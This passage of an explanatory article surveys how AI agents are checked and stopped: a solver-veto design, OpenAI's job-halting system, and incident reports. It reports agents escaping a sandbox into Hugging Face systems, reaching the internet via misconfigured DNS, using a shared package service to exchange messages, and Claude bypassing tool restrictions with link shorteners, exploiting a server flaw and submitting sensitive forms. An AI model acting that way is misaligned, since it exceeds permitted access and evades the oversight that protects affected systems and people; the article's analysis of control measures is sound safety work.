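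### Putting a solver in charge

GURU, a system built by the Los Angeles company MSBAI, checks its learned agents differently. The agents propose actions, such as how to set up an airflow simulation. A rules engine compares each important action with hard limits and can veto it, however good it is otherwise. A validated solver, a conventional program that engineers have tested against known results, then makes the final decision. Language models translate requests into the system's format and help people review the evidence, but make no important decisions.

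The rules engine works on records that label every number with its unit. Such labels would also have helped the shop, because a price marked as cents can't be mistaken for dollars.

Grosvenor and colleagues present this as the Simplex pattern applied across a whole hierarchy of agents. They report the most evidence for aerodynamics, where a program divides the air around an aircraft into small cells and repeats its calculations until the answers settle, or converge. Setting up the cells badly can prevent convergence.

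| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulating airflow around unfamiliar aircraft shapes | 74 percent of 100 cases converged on a single attempt, up from under 1 percent |
| Placing cells properly in the thin layer of air next to the surface | The rules accounted for 13 percentage points of the result |
| Operating ParaView, a program that displays simulation results | Success rose from 55 to 75 percent with facts from a knowledge graph and extra training for each role |
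| Estimating the risk of collisions in orbit | A learned model combined with conventional orbit calculations scored highest of five methods |

The first result is a very large improvement, though MSBAI was testing its own product. With only 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 82 percent. The rate also measures how often the simulation settles on an answer, which can still be wrong if somebody gave it the wrong shape or speed. As for the other applications, the aircraft teams that GURU coordinates are simulated, and parts of its design for controlling a nuclear reactor are still research goals.

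The solver is only a limited backup, because it can calculate the airflow around a wing but can't select the next wing to try. If GURU's learned agents failed, engineers would have to set up simulations themselves again. Collision warning is closer to the Simplex design, because conventional orbit calculations can assess a possible collision without a learned model, though perhaps not quickly enough for tens of thousands of objects.

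The design also depends on the task having a solver. Physicists have equations for airflow and orbits, but nobody has one for whether a letter will satisfy a customer or whether a new checkout page is easier to use. Zheng and colleagues make the same distinction when they call for independent checks wherever engineers can formally specify what counts as a correct answer.

A simple check can catch some software errors but not others. In the shop's migration, a short program can confirm that the total of the new prices in cents is exactly 100 times the old total in dollars. This would reveal that the script had stopped early, but not that 20,000 prices were already in cents, because the script multiplied those by 100 too, as instructed. The check establishes that the agent followed the specification, but a person still has to make sure the specification is right.

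### Halting a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI relies heavily on stopping its most capable models when it does research on them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers three stages: research, use by its own staff and release to the public. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers. Once someone decides to stop or pause a job, the output ends within 35 seconds.

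Output also stops if Control Room breaks down, even if nobody has noticed. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that the halt happens in the systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. The delay before a halt occurs because those systems store each permission for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

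The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. On 20 September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured DNS service, which looks up internet addresses. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job kept running for about another two and a half hours, so 35 seconds would be a small part of the delay. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, so in that case nobody has to decide first.

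OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. It had already isolated its models more strictly after an incident in July, when models escaped during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be kept apart from one another and off the internet, but they had used a single internal service for storing software packages both to exchange messages and to get online.

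Halting suits research because a training job has saved copies to return to and is supposed to affect little outside its sandbox, so an unnecessary halt mostly wastes computing time. When OpenAI's staff start using a model for their own work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI then relies less on isolation and more on monitoring, classifiers and the model's training to behave as its developers intend. A sudden halt at that stage could leave something like the shop's half-converted price list, so stopping is safest where the agent's work affects the fewest people.

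### Agents that work around a restriction

A pilot who finds the controls heavy should pull harder or use the trim. An AI agent can respond similarly when a tool call fails, by retrying or looking for another way to do the task. That is useful if the tool is broken but harmful if someone restricted it on purpose.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in both tests and everyday work where Claude did things it should not have done. Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In other cases it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world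 impact minimal, and much less serious than the security incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

These cases weaken the case for any fallback that blocks an action and expects the agent to stop, because in most of them Claude looked for another way instead. Anthropic had already advised outside testers to make sure that every test has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task often try other routes. It also tells them to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". In the incidents that prompted this advice, Claude had been told it had no internet access when the connection was open, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it reached were real.

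Clearer instructions help an agent that mistakes a limit for a fault, but a fallback designed to handle faults does not deal with a system that resists being replaced.

Removing the internet connection depends less on the model following its instructions. By the end of August, Anthropic had adopted a rule that its own and its partners' cybersecurity tests run without internet access unless a test needs it. A model in an offline test can't reach a real website by misreading its instructions, though it might still find a way out of the sandbox. Offline tests also can't show how a model behaves on live websites, where many customers will use it.
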